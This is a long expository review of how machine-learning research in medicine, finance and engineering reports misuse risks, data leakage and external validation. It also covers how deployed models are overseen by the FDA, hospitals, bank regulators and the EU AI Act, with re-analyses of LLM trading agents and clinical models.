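### Every paper or only the hazardous ones

One view is that every applied paper should address misuse, because doing so takes only a paragraph and authors can't reliably recognise a hazardous paper without first thinking about it. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which researchers repurposed a drug discovery model, and within hours it had generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, although few people would have considered an ordinary drug discovery paper hazardous.

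The other view is that requiring every paper to discuss misuse would mostly produce filler. A model that predicts which bearing will fail has no obvious misuse, so researchers would have to invent one or copy a standard sentence. Even among the 57 advanced biological tools that RAND and its partner selected, about half fell outside the red and amber categories. The NeurIPS guidelines partly support this view, since they don't require a paper on a general algorithm for training neural networks to mention that the algorithm could speed up the making of deepfakes.

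Chan and colleagues favour thresholds, with greater duties for more dangerous capabilities, but they observe that developers and policymakers have not agreed on clear boundaries. Chan and colleagues' own ratings show why this is hard. They rate protein design as a moderate risk by itself, but a higher one if the user can also order DNA or have an automated laboratory run experiments. A paper's author often can't know whether a future user will be able to do either.

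A combination seems best. Every author could say whether the work makes some harmful act noticeably easier than existing tools do, and why. Only those who answer "yes" or "unsure" would write a full statement. This would spare researchers who study bearings most of the work, and it would remove the main weakness of "N/A", which is that readers can't tell what it means.

### Whether the statements inform anyone

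Birhane and colleagues list several common reasons for leaving such matters out of papers: long-term effects are too hard to predict, they are outside the expertise of machine learning researchers, and impact statements are mere bureaucracy. The point about expertise is partly right, since a radiologist who trains a model to alter scans may know little about insurance fraud. But the radiologist knows how realistic the scans are and whether a specialist can detect the change, and an insurer would find that useful.

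Some statements about misuse are more detailed, and so more informative, than others. *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025) collects 10 to 20 examples from developers of biological tools and sorts them by what the developers had done. The weakest only acknowledge that someone could misuse the tool. One of the strongest comes from the developers of AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs model that predicts the structures of molecules. They acknowledged the risk, tested for it and consulted more than 50 experts. The collection can't show how common either kind is, because its compilers looked for papers and developers that addressed misuse.

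A detailed account of safeguards can also make a model seem safer than it is. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left out the sequences of viruses that infect humans. Chan and colleagues cite a later study that partly undid this by training the model further. Readers need to know both that developers filtered the data and whether anyone tried to get around the filter. Epoch AI recorded only whether safeguards existed and did not assess how well they worked.

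None of the counts measured whether a misuse statement led anyone to act differently. In the trial of the ARRIVE checklist, a request to complete a form barely improved reporting, which is a reason to expect little from a rule that no one enforces.

### Whether the statements draw attention to hazards

Describing a misuse could also give someone the idea, and a public list of dangerous models without safeguards would help people who want to misuse them. People who study biological risks take this seriously. Epoch AI removed the details of safeguards from its public database, so researchers with a legitimate interest have to request them. RAND plans to publish summaries from its new observatory but keep detailed assessments for trusted government users.

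This is a good argument against publishing details but a weak one against general statements. Criminals already know that insurers pay claims on the basis of scans, so they would learn almost nothing from a sentence about altered scans, but a lot from an account of which alterations escape detection. Authors could state the general risk in the paper and send the details to the editor in confidence.

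However, secrecy makes audits harder. Outsiders can't use the public data to check how Epoch AI coded safeguards, as they can recheck Zhang's published codes for trading papers.

### Editors, funders and developers

Editors can require a statement and ask an expert to review it, but by the time a paper reaches them, the researchers have finished the work and may already have put it online. About 58% of the models in Epoch AI's database had public code for running them, and 23% had public weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model. As Chan and colleagues explain, once the weights are public, developers can no longer monitor use, withdraw access or screen outputs. Safeguards that an editor requests after that can improve the paper, but they don't make the released model safer.

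Funders can act before the work starts, for example by making a grant conditional on a plan for release. Universities produced most of the models in Epoch AI's database, so funders could influence how many of them are released. Funders have much less influence over companies, which account for a much larger share of the most notable models. They also decide on grants before anyone knows how capable a model will be, so they would need to review the plan again before release.

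Developers control how their models are released. NTI's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* includes a framework for managed access to biological tools, in which developers set access levels according to risk and check that users are legitimate. RAND is planning a calculator that developers could use to estimate a model's risk from its features and release plans. A journal or funder could ask for this estimate, which would be easier to check than an unexplained N/A but would not certify that the model is safe.

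Funders and developers are better placed than editors to prevent severe harm from the few models that could contribute to it. Editors are better placed to deal with the much larger number of ordinary applied papers, where the realistic dangers are fraud or intrusive screening and a clear warning may be enough. Manufacturers may also have legal duties on foreseeable misuse, whatever the original paper said.

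## What happens to results when the missing tests are run

An audit can show that a paper lacks a test, but not what the test would have found. A credit model without an out-of-time test may still work well on later borrowers. Someone has to run the test to learn whether its absence matters, and researchers do this in three main ways.

| Design | What researchers do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
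|---|---|---|---|
| Re-analysis | Repeat a paper's analysis with an error corrected | Whether the error produced the result | Whether the corrected model works elsewhere |
| New data | Test an existing model on data from another place or time | How well the model works there | Why its performance changed |
| Planted error | Add an error to a sound analysis on purpose | How much the error can raise a score | How many papers contain the error |

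Re-analysis requires the paper's data and usually its code. Deliberately adding an error to an analysis requires neither, so it is often the easiest design. However, it measures the error's effect only if researchers also run the same analysis without the error.

### Leakage in 17 fields

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) surveyed 22 papers from 17 fields that described errors in how researchers in a given field used machine learning. All 22 described data leakage, and together they identified 294 affected papers. Kapoor and Narayanan sorted the leaks into eight types.

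| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers score a model on the data that trained it |
| Preparing training and test data together | Researchers create artificial cases of a rare outcome before splitting the data |
| Choosing inputs on all the data | Researchers keep the inputs that best match the outcome, test cases included |
| Duplicates | The same record is in both the training and test sets |
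| Illegitimate inputs | A model predicts high blood pressure from the use of blood pressure drugs |
| Training on the future | A forecasting model trains on data from after the test period |
| Related samples | Images of one patient are in both sets |
| Unrepresentative test data | A test of an autism model leaves out borderline cases |

The last type is leakage only in a broad sense. Leaving out borderline cases makes a test too easy, but it doesn't give the model information it would lack in real use. An audit with a narrower definition would therefore find fewer affected papers.

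The 294 papers can't be used to calculate how common leakage is, because they are not a sample of any larger set of papers. Fields use different names for the same errors, so Kapoor and Narayanan couldn't search for them systematically, and they present the number as a lower bound. Most of the 22 papers had also checked only published text, which misses errors that are visible only in code. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) reports that an updated version of the survey had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024. The count would rise with more reviews even if leakage had become no more common.

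### Civil war forecasts with the leaks removed

A paper with leakage may still have reached the right conclusion. To see how often leakage changes conclusions, Kapoor and Narayanan re-analysed research that predicts civil wars from data such as a country's income and form of government. Several papers claimed that complex models, such as random forests, did far better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method.

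A systematic search found 124 papers. Twelve of them focused on predicting civil war, tested on separate data, and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 had leakage, and these were the only ones that claimed complex models were better. In three of the four, the leakage came from filling in missing values. One paper filled in the training and test data together, and two wrongly reused a dataset whose missing values had already been filled in. The fourth paper used inputs that were stand-ins for the outcome.

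With the data leakage removed, complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUROC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. All four had appeared in leading political science journals.

If leakage were unrelated to what a paper claimed, there would be a 1 in 495 chance that four leaks among 12 papers would fall on exactly the four that claimed complex models beat simple ones. Kapoor and Narayanan knew which papers made that claim and may have checked them more closely, but that is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. A leak that helps complex models more than simple ones will produce this kind of claim, so readers have reason to be most suspicious of a field's strongest-looking results.

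Another weakness besides leakage was that nine of the 12 papers compared models without any significance test or measure of uncertainty. One of the nine had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data. Its model had an AUROC of 0.85, but the 95% interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than the alternatives in the same paper.

### Intensive care models at new hospitals

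A model can also do worse at a new hospital even when the original paper contains no error. To measure the drop, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, reviewed 572 studies of models that use routine records to warn of death, sepsis or other acute problems within seven days. Only 84 (14.7%) tested the model at a hospital that contributed no training data, although the share rose from 7% in 2018 to 24% in the latest year counted.

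AUROC was on average 0.037 lower at the new hospital in the 82 studies that reported it (95% interval 0.027 to 0.052). Given 100 pairs of patients in which one deteriorated and the other did not, a model that ranked 85 pairs correctly at its own hospital would rank about 81 correctly at another.

This looks like a loss of about 4%, but guessing already gets half the pairs right. Measured against the model's lead over guessing, the loss is larger:

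0.037 / (0.85 − 0.50) = 11%

Rockenschaub and colleagues give a relative loss of 7% to 23%, apparently calculated this way for models of different quality.

Results also varied widely around the average. AUROC fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases, with a largest fall of 0.391, and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. Because a few results were extreme, Rockenschaub and colleagues used a statistical method that gives outliers less weight. A simple average would probably show a larger loss.

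Some of the loss may have causes other than the model. AUROC can fall just because the new hospital has a narrower mix of patients, since it is harder to rank patients who are all severely ill than a group in which some are nearly well. Also, when a study tried several algorithms, Rockenschaub and colleagues recorded the one with the best internal score, and chance probably inflated that score slightly.

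If a model doubled every patient's risk score at the new hospital, staff could get far more alarms, but AUROC would not show the change. It also does not show a doubling of every borrower's risk in a recession.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, reviewed 47 studies on one of these problems, a sudden loss of kidney function. Fourteen had external validation. These are some of their results:

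| Best model in the study | Internal AUROC | External AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence transformer, two-day forecast | 0.787 | 0.656 | −0.131 |
| LightGBM | 0.853 | 0.755 | −0.098 |
| Neural network, first outside dataset | 0.799 | 0.763 | −0.036 |
| The same network, second outside dataset | 0.799 | 0.676 | −0.123 |
| XGBoost | 0.902 | 0.889 | −0.013 |
| XGBoost, in another study | 0.940 | 0.951 | +0.011 |

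In at least four of the 14 studies, performance fell by about 0.1 or more on some outside data. The neural network is the most useful example for a hospital because its performance fell a little on one outside dataset and a great deal on another, so a single external test could have suggested either a small drop or a large one.

The small rise in the last row is doubtful. Shi and colleagues also report a sensitivity and specificity of 1.000 for that model, which would require an AUROC of almost exactly 1. Either one of the figures is wrong or they come from different data.

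The kidney results are not independent of the larger review, because both cover many models built on the same public data. Two American datasets, MIMIC and eICU, appeared in 70 of Rockenschaub and colleagues' 84 externally tested studies, and 36 used no other data. A hospital in another country therefore can't assume its own loss would be about 0.037.

### Trading agents on the same dates and over 20 years

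In finance, the most quoted re-run is of FinMem, the trading system whose developers chose its risk setting by comparing returns in the test period. *FinMem* (2023) reported a return of 23.3% on Microsoft shares between 6 October 2022 and 10 April 2023. The "risk-seeking" setting beat the other two on only one of the five shares, Microsoft. The return formula left out trading costs.

In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) reran FinMem on the same dates and deducted commission.

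| Share | FinMem as reported | Re-run with GPT-4o mini | Re-run with GPT-4o | Buying and holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 61.8% | 19.9% | 5.3% | −20.5% |
| Netflix | 36.4% | 32.5% | 16.2% | 43.1% |
| Amazon | 4.9% | 2.8% | −20.1% | −13.3% |
| Microsoft | 23.3% | −7.1% | 12.8% | 21.2% |

All eight re-runs earned less than the original paper reported. Commission is unlikely to be the main reason. It was $0.0049 per share, or about 0.002% of a $250 share, with a minimum of $0.99 per order, so it would matter much only if the simulated orders were very small. The original also used a different language model, GPT-4 Turbo, and chose the best risk setting after the runs.

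Some of the difference has nothing to do with the agent. *FinMem* gives a return of 14.7% for holding Microsoft shares, against 21.2% in the re-run. *FinMem* added up logarithmic returns, but converting its figure to an ordinary return raises it only to 15.8%. The two teams must have used different prices or calculations, so a gap of a few percentage points between their results means little.

Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, write that FinMem's 23% return on Microsoft became −22% in a slightly different period once costs were included, and they credit this result to Li and colleagues. But Li and colleagues copied the −22% from the paper that introduced FinCon rather than running the test themselves. FinCon is a newer trading system by many of the same developers as FinMem, and its paper used FinMem as a comparison.

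The FinCon test ran for two months longer, to 10 June 2023, but the extra months can't explain the reversal. To go from a gain of 23% to a loss of 22%, FinMem would have had to lose 37% in those two months:

0.78 / 1.23 − 1 = −37%

Microsoft shares rose by about 9% over the same two months. The two results must come from runs that differed in some other way, such as the settings or the language model. The −22% result is still evidence that FinMem's results are unstable, but it isn't evidence that a slightly later end date or trading costs reversed them.

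Li and colleagues' longer tests are much better evidence. The tests covered 2004 to 2024 in one-year windows. For each window, Li and colleagues chose shares from the companies in the S&P 500 at the start, including those that later left the stock exchange. They tested FinMem and another agent, FinAgent, on shares chosen in several ways, including picking five at random and picking those that had recently risen most.

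| Strategy | Random shares: yearly return | Random shares: Sharpe ratio | Recent winners: yearly return | Recent winners: Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying and holding | 6.7% | 0.32 | 9.9% | 0.38 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 14.0% | 0.10 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | 3.6% | 0.03 |

FinMem did worse than buying and holding on every measure here. On recent winners, FinAgent had a higher average return and lower average volatility than buying and holding, but a lower average Sharpe ratio. This is possible because Li and colleagues averaged the ratios of many separate tests, and a few very large gains can raise the average return while adding little to the average ratio. FinAgent returned 6.6 percentage points more than its exposure to the market would explain, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.35).

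The language models had probably read about much of the test period in training. Li and colleagues argue that this should have helped the agents, so their failure counts more heavily against them. That argument is fair for these two agents, but the long tests used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and provide little evidence about agents built on the much stronger models of 2026.

Li and colleagues also conclude that the agents are too cautious when markets rise and too bold when they fall. The claim about falling markets has little support, because they define a bear market as a calendar year in which the index fell by at least 20%, and 2008 seems to be the only such year in the period.

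### A planted leak in fraud detection

*Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* shows how easily a leak can produce a publishable result. The study used the two-day European dataset that dominates card fraud research and deliberately created artificial frauds before splitting the data into training and test sets. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 16 units then caught 99.9% of frauds (recall), and 99.2% of its alarms were correct (precision). With no hidden layer, it still caught 94% of frauds.

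These scores matched or beat those of many elaborate published methods. But the paper includes no run of the same network with the data split first, so nobody can tell how much of the 99.9% came from the leak. A simple model might catch most of the frauds in this dataset even without the leak.

The same mistake also distorts precision in a way that anyone can calculate. Adding artificial frauds before the split makes half of the test set fraudulent, whereas only about 173 of every 100,000 real transactions are. At the reported scores, the network would wrongly flag about 0.8% of honest transactions. On 100,000 real ones, that means about 805 false alarms and 173 frauds caught:

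173 / (173 + 805) = 18%

Even if the leak had not helped the network at all, more than four in five of a bank's alarms would be false, rather than one in 125.

### Which leaks matter most

Two experiments from 2026 compared sound analyses directly with leaky ones. Roth ran both kinds of analysis on the same splits of 2,047 datasets, which had a median of about 1,900 rows, and compared their AUROC. Sharma, in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, made 600 such comparisons on eight datasets, using three kinds of model and five leaks.

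| Error | Average change in AUROC | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling inputs using all the data | At most 0.005 | Roth |
| | −0.0001 | Sharma |
| Filling gaps with medians from all the data | −0.001 | Sharma |
| Choosing inputs using all the data, with many inputs | +0.018 | Roth |
| | +0.019 | Sharma |
| Replacing categories with their average outcome in all the data | +0.024 | Sharma |
| Choosing a model by its test score | +0.040 | Roth |
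| Reporting the best of ten random starts | +0.045 | Roth |
| Copying test rows into the training data | +0.015 | Sharma |
| | More than +0.07 at the extreme | Roth |

In both experiments, scaling inputs on the whole dataset before the split barely affected the results, though textbooks often warn against it. Subtracting the overall average is one example. An average over thousands of rows changes very little when the test rows are included, and it contains no information about their outcomes.

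Errors do more damage when they let the outcomes of test cases into the model. Suppose researchers replace each postcode with the share of its borrowers who defaulted. If a postcode has only two borrowers, half of that number comes from the borrower whose outcome the model is supposed to predict. In Sharma's experiment, a made-up category with no real connection to the outcome raised AUROC by 0.059 when each value covered about two rows, and by only 0.006 when it covered fifty.

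Filling in missing values was harmless for Sharma but overturned conclusions about civil wars, probably because the methods differed. Filling gaps with a median doesn't use the outcome. More elaborate methods estimate each missing value from the other columns, and if one of those columns is the outcome, the filled-in values can contain information about what the model is supposed to predict.

Choosing the best result on the test data mostly takes advantage of chance variation, so the effect shrinks as the data grow. Roth found that the gain from picking the best random start had vanished by 5,000 rows. A hospital can worry less about this error in a study of 50,000 patients than in one of 500.

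An audit that gives every kind of leak the same weight can therefore mislead. If 60% of the papers in a field scaled their data before splitting off the test set and 5% chose their models on test data, the second error could easily be the bigger problem.

The effects can be larger than these averages. Nearly all the datasets in both experiments had rows that the researchers treated as unrelated, but hospital and factory data often have many rows from one patient or machine. In Vieira and colleagues' bearing experiment, putting recordings from the same bearings in both the training and test sets raised AUROC from about 0.6 to 1.0 on two datasets, roughly ten times the effect of choosing a model by its test score.

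Leakage through time is also easy to underestimate. Roth found an average effect of 0.023 where the data changed over time, but only 14 datasets had verified dates. Sharma used only random splits, which put past and future data in both the training and test sets, so the tests can't show whether a model would fail on later data.

### Which papers and models get a second test

Researchers tend to start by re-running papers that look suspicious or make large claims, which makes errors seem more common than they are. For example, if correcting errors would overturn the results of 15 out of 20 papers with large claims but only four out of 80 others, the true rate of overturned results is 19%. A team that re-ran only the 20 papers with large claims would find a rate of 75%.

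The civil war study is better than most in this respect, because Kapoor and Narayanan checked every paper that met their criteria, whatever it claimed. They found leakage in four of 12 (33%), but with so few papers the 95% interval runs from about 14% to 61%.

The requirement for shared code and data could bias the estimate in the opposite direction, because researchers who share their code may be more careful than those who don't. Nobody outside the team can re-run the studies that don't share theirs. Only three of the nine trading systems that Li and colleagues list had public code.

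External tests in medicine may make models look better than they are for a similar reason. Authors with a strong model and good connections to other hospitals are more likely to test it elsewhere, and they may leave out a test that went badly. Rockenschaub and colleagues saw no obvious sign of publication bias, but they could examine only published results. If models in the 488 studies without an external test would have lost twice as much performance as those in the 84 with one, the average loss across all 572 would be about 0.07 instead of 0.037. The opposite is also possible, since many authors seem to have run an external test mainly because a second public dataset was free to use.

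A random sample would settle much of this. A funder could draw 100 papers from one field, ask for the code and data, and pay a team to correct any errors and test the models on new data. If authors refused, their papers would stay in the sample and count as a separate result. The computing would be cheap for some fields. Li and colleagues estimate that their main set of 20-year tests cost about $700 in language model fees.

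## Oversight of deployed systems: what is checked and what papers can supply

Outside researchers depend on what a paper's authors choose to share, but the people who oversee a model in use, such as a hospital committee, a bank's validation team or a regulator, can sometimes demand more. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access, and a reader of a published paper may have none of them. With black-box access, an auditor can only try inputs and see the outputs. White-box access includes the model's internal numbers, and "outside-the-box" access includes the code, documents, data and internal test results.

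Even findings made with full access go out of date. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that evidence that a model copes with one kind of change doesn't show that it copes with another, and that old results become less relevant when the data, the model or its surroundings change.

### Medical devices: the full file and the public summary

A company that wants to sell an AI system as a medical device in the United States usually needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Nearly all such devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI for heart scans, notes that this clearance doesn't establish that patients benefit.

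The public can see only a summary of what a company submits to the FDA. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted the details available for 691 AI devices cleared up to 2023.

| Detail | Devices (of 691) |
|---|---|
| Type of study | 368 (53%) |
| Number of patients or samples | 323 (47%) |
| Whether researchers collected new data or used old records | 305 (44%) |
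| At least some newly collected (prospective) data | 53 (8%) |
| Test sites | 127 (18%) |
| Any assessment of bias | 60 (9%) |
| Patients' demographic characteristics | 31 (4%) |
| A randomised trial | 6 (1%) |

The 53 devices with prospective data are 8% of the total but 17% of the 305 with a description of their data collection. The table doesn't directly show how many devices were tested at several sites, but at least three quarters of the 127 with site information were tested at two or more. The public can therefore confirm multi-site testing for about 14% to 18% of all the devices.

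These counts show what the summaries disclose, and the FDA may have seen far more. A low count is therefore weak evidence that the FDA saw too little, but strong evidence that a hospital can't judge most of these devices from public documents.

Published studies of commercial products fill only some of the gaps. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* examined 545 validation studies of AI products for radiology. Researchers reported the number of patients by age, sex or ethnicity in 392 studies (72%), but reported the product's performance in any of these groups in only 83 (15%). They reported both in 77, leaving 315 studies with patient counts but no results by group. Some groups were probably too small for a reliable estimate, but reporting the raw numbers would still let others combine them across studies.

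Evidence on whether AI devices improve patient outcomes is rarer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* covers every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. The search relied partly on automated queries and trial links in FDA summaries, so it could have missed some studies. Even if it missed nine out of ten, the share of devices tested on patient outcomes would still be about 2%. Not every device needs a trial of patient outcomes. Software that measures the volume of a heart chamber, for example, can be useful if its measurements are accurate.

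Recalls show some of the failures that appear after clearance. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 devices (6%) to 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of clearance. The other 94% don't necessarily work well, because a recall happens only if someone notices a problem. If both the software and the doctor miss a tumour, the manufacturer may never hear about it.

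Repeating the audits of FDA summaries is becoming easier. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* used a language model to read the summaries for 130 devices. The model's answers matched earlier human coding in 97% of cases on whether a study was prospective and 86% on whether it had several sites. But the FDA could make this work unnecessary by asking companies to enter the number of sites and similar facts in fixed fields.

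### Hospitals: the Epic sepsis model and local tests

Many models in hospitals never go through FDA review. The best-known example is a sepsis model from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Hundreds of hospitals had it before Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published an independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

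They examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the alert threshold they studied, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis:

share of sepsis cases found: 843 / 2,552 = 33%

share of alerts that were right: 843 / 6,971 = 12%

Staff using Epic's sepsis model would have had to respond to about eight alerts for each patient with sepsis they found, and would have received no alert for 1,709 other patients with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported to its customers. Epic later overhauled the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. A test at one hospital doesn't show how the model performed everywhere, but it did show that wide use was no substitute for a published test.

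About 65% of the 2,425 hospitals that answered a 2023 national survey used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota's summary of a 2025 study in *Health Affairs*. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. About 40% of responding hospitals (0.65 × 0.61) therefore used predictive models and had evaluated them for accuracy.

Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models, made higher profits or belonged to a larger health system. The hospitals that rely most on a supplier's model therefore seem least likely to check it.

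Newer figures look better. According to ASTP (2025), the US government's office for health technology policy, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports that 82% of these hospitals evaluated accuracy, 74% evaluated bias, and 79% evaluated performance after installation. Practice has probably improved, but differences in the questions may explain part of the large one-year rise in accuracy evaluation, from 61% to 82%. The *Health Affairs* study covered tests inside the hospital, which is a stricter standard than counting any evaluation.

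ASTP also found that fewer hospitals evaluated all or most of their models. A hospital that tests one of its ten models can truthfully report evaluating predictive AI. Neither survey checked what the tests involved, so a hospital that ran a careful test could give the same answer as one that looked at 20 cases.

### Banks: from the 2011 guidance to the 2026 guidance

Banks have the most developed rules of the three sectors. In the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), two US bank regulators set out how banks should control the risk of relying on models (the OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks). Validation has three parts under this guidance:

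- Staff check whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense.
- They monitor the model in use, which includes checking its inputs and comparing it with other models.
- They compare its predictions with what actually happened.

People who neither built nor use the model should generally do this work, and they should have enough authority to get the model changed. If they find serious deficiencies, the bank should restrict the model or not use it. Banks should also study how often staff overrule a model and whether they turn out to be right. None of the primary care studies described earlier reported how often doctors overrode the AI.

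The regulators also required forecasts to be compared with outcomes from a later period that was not used to build the model. A random held-out sample does not meet this requirement, and most of the credit scoring papers described earlier would not have met it.

On 17 April 2026, these two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 document with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the three parts but gives banks more freedom.

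| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which banks | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Who validates | Generally people with no part in building or using the model | Objective experts with enough independence; rigour matters more than who reports to whom |
| When | Before use, then a review at least once a year | Generally before first use, then as often as the model warrants |
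| Tests on later data | Comparison with outcomes from a period not used to build the model | Out-of-time tests and comparisons with outcomes are among the options |
| Models from suppliers | Same principles apply | Same principles apply, even if the supplier withholds code or data |
| Generative AI and AI agents | No exclusion | Excluded |

A bank can't face supervisory criticism merely for not following the 2026 guidance, although regulators can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices. The 2011 document was also called guidance, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that it was a rule, according to an opinion article in American Banker.

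The same article argues that regulators were right to stop applying the old framework to language models but took a risk by not replacing it. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use AI. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents, which it calls "super intelligence" after a recent executive order. Examiners can look at the possible consequences of a failure rather than how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can make payments may therefore need tighter control than a powerful model that only drafts text.

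The framework also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. That is close to a request for failure analysis. However, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework places no requirements on banks.

In routine examinations, the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about AI governance, suppliers and ways to shut a system down, according to Tolomia (2026) in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, also have a new set of questions and risk levels, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. The state agencies' work matters for small banks because the federal guidance mostly leaves them out.

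None of this shows how well banks test their models, because neither the banks nor their examiners publish the results. Under the 2011 guidance, published research should generally support a model's design, so a bank has less support than it seems if the research it cites contains data leakage or covers only two days of card payments in 2013.

### Trading agents in use

Bank guidance doesn't cover platforms where people let language models trade their money. The fullest record of such trading comes from a company that runs two of these platforms. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a record that spans roughly six months, though trading took place on only about 90 days. The first platform ran for 21 days in February and March 2026, and the second ran from 8 June to 15 August.

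On the first, 3,505 accounts traded 12 highly speculative cryptocurrencies with real money and paid a 2.3% fee on every trade. The median account ended with about half its money, and 16% made a profit. The high fee makes these results a poor test of whether the agents could pick good trades.

The second platform had 500 to 599 agents, most of them trading with simulated money at live prices. They had lost $217,000 in total by 26 July, of which $148,000 came from the trades themselves and the rest from fees. The simulation had no slippage (the cost of trading at a slightly worse price than expected) and closed failing positions later than a real exchange would, so real losses could well have been larger.

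Barton and colleagues compared the agents with human traders on the same exchange over four days in August. The agents made money on 41% of 353 completed trades and the humans on 50%, but this difference is uncertain. Treating the trades as independent gives a 95% interval of about 36% to 46% for the agents. Barton and colleagues warn that such intervals are about 2.5 times too narrow in their data, because trades on the same day tend to win or lose together. Widening the interval by that factor gives about 28% to 54%, which includes the humans' 50%. The humans also came from a leaderboard, which may leave out people who lost heavily and quit.

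The record is more useful for its failure analysis, which covers 6,400 closed positions. The agents could use leverage (borrowing to take a larger position). A careful trader uses less leverage when prices are volatile. The agents' median leverage was five times their stake in all six groups of positions sorted by volatility, even though prices moved 5.7 times as much in the most volatile group as in the calmest. From the calmest group to the most volatile, the median return fell from −0.11% to −0.98%, and the share of positions that ended in liquidation (a forced sale after heavy losses) rose from 0.7% to 4.3%.

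Just 205 liquidations accounted for 74% of gross losses. Agents that followed price trends and used the highest trading frequency setting held 11% of all positions but had 62% of the liquidations. An average return would not have shown this pattern, and anyone who knew about it could have changed one setting in response.

Telling the agents to be careful didn't seem to work. Agents that worked out how far the price could move before liquidation were liquidated more often than those that didn't (5.8% against 1.2%), probably because they did the calculation mainly when taking bigger risks. Automatic orders would have worked better. Barton and colleagues calculated that closing every position at a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points, but none of the 16 exit rules they tried would have made the agents profitable.

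The company plans to sell better agents, so it has an interest in the results. But the main findings are unflattering, and Barton and colleagues also report three earlier claims they had to withdraw. Their warning about noise should interest anyone who monitors such systems, because a few weeks of profits can't show which of two agents is better. Agents with identical instructions ended up about $3,500 apart, and in one case starting the same agent 15 minutes later turned a loss of $88 into a gain of $21.

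### Car perception: leakage that engineers noticed

There is much less evidence on deployed models in engineering. Car safety standards predate the widespread use of machine learning and provide little guidance on keeping test data separate from training data. For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people at one carmaker about how they handle this separation. All ten worked on software that detects objects on the road or monitors people inside the car.

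All six people who prepared data or built and tested models had encountered leakage, in university or personal projects or at work. The usual cause, which also undermines results in bearing papers, was splitting closely related data between training and validation sets. One engineer had combined images from different vehicles and randomly assigned 70% to training and 30% to validation, so nearly identical images from one drive could be in both sets. Another team found recordings of the same place from opposite directions. Those images look different, but a model may still learn the place.

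People who had encountered leakage at work said they found it during feasibility studies or pilots, long before a product reached the road. Results that looked too good were one warning sign. Engineers also used software to find similar images, and used location data to group recordings from the same area. One person had allowed leakage on purpose because a pilot had too little data, and the company never released that model.

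Babu and colleagues suggest that the company's controls work well once a model moves towards production. The interviews can't establish that, because engineers could describe only the leaks they had found, not any that reached a finished car unnoticed. Three of the five researchers work for a carmaker, Volvo Cars, and ten people at one company can't represent the industry.

The study shows that prevention depended mainly on experience rather than a written policy. The two design engineers and two verification engineers had never come across leakage at work, and one designer didn't consider it part of the job. If the people who check the finished system think mainly about whether the tests cover enough situations, they may not ask whether those situations were also in the training data. Several interviewees recommended a simple remedy, which is to keep a test set that nobody can alter or train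 on.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will impose similar duties across several sectors. It applies them to "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring for individuals but not fraud detection. Providers, meaning the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, will have four duties that correspond closely to the practices missing from papers:

- **Risk management (Article 9).** The provider must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, including those from "reasonably foreseeable misuse".
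- **Accuracy and robustness (Article 15).** The system must perform consistently and cope with errors and faults. The provider must state its accuracy in the instructions.
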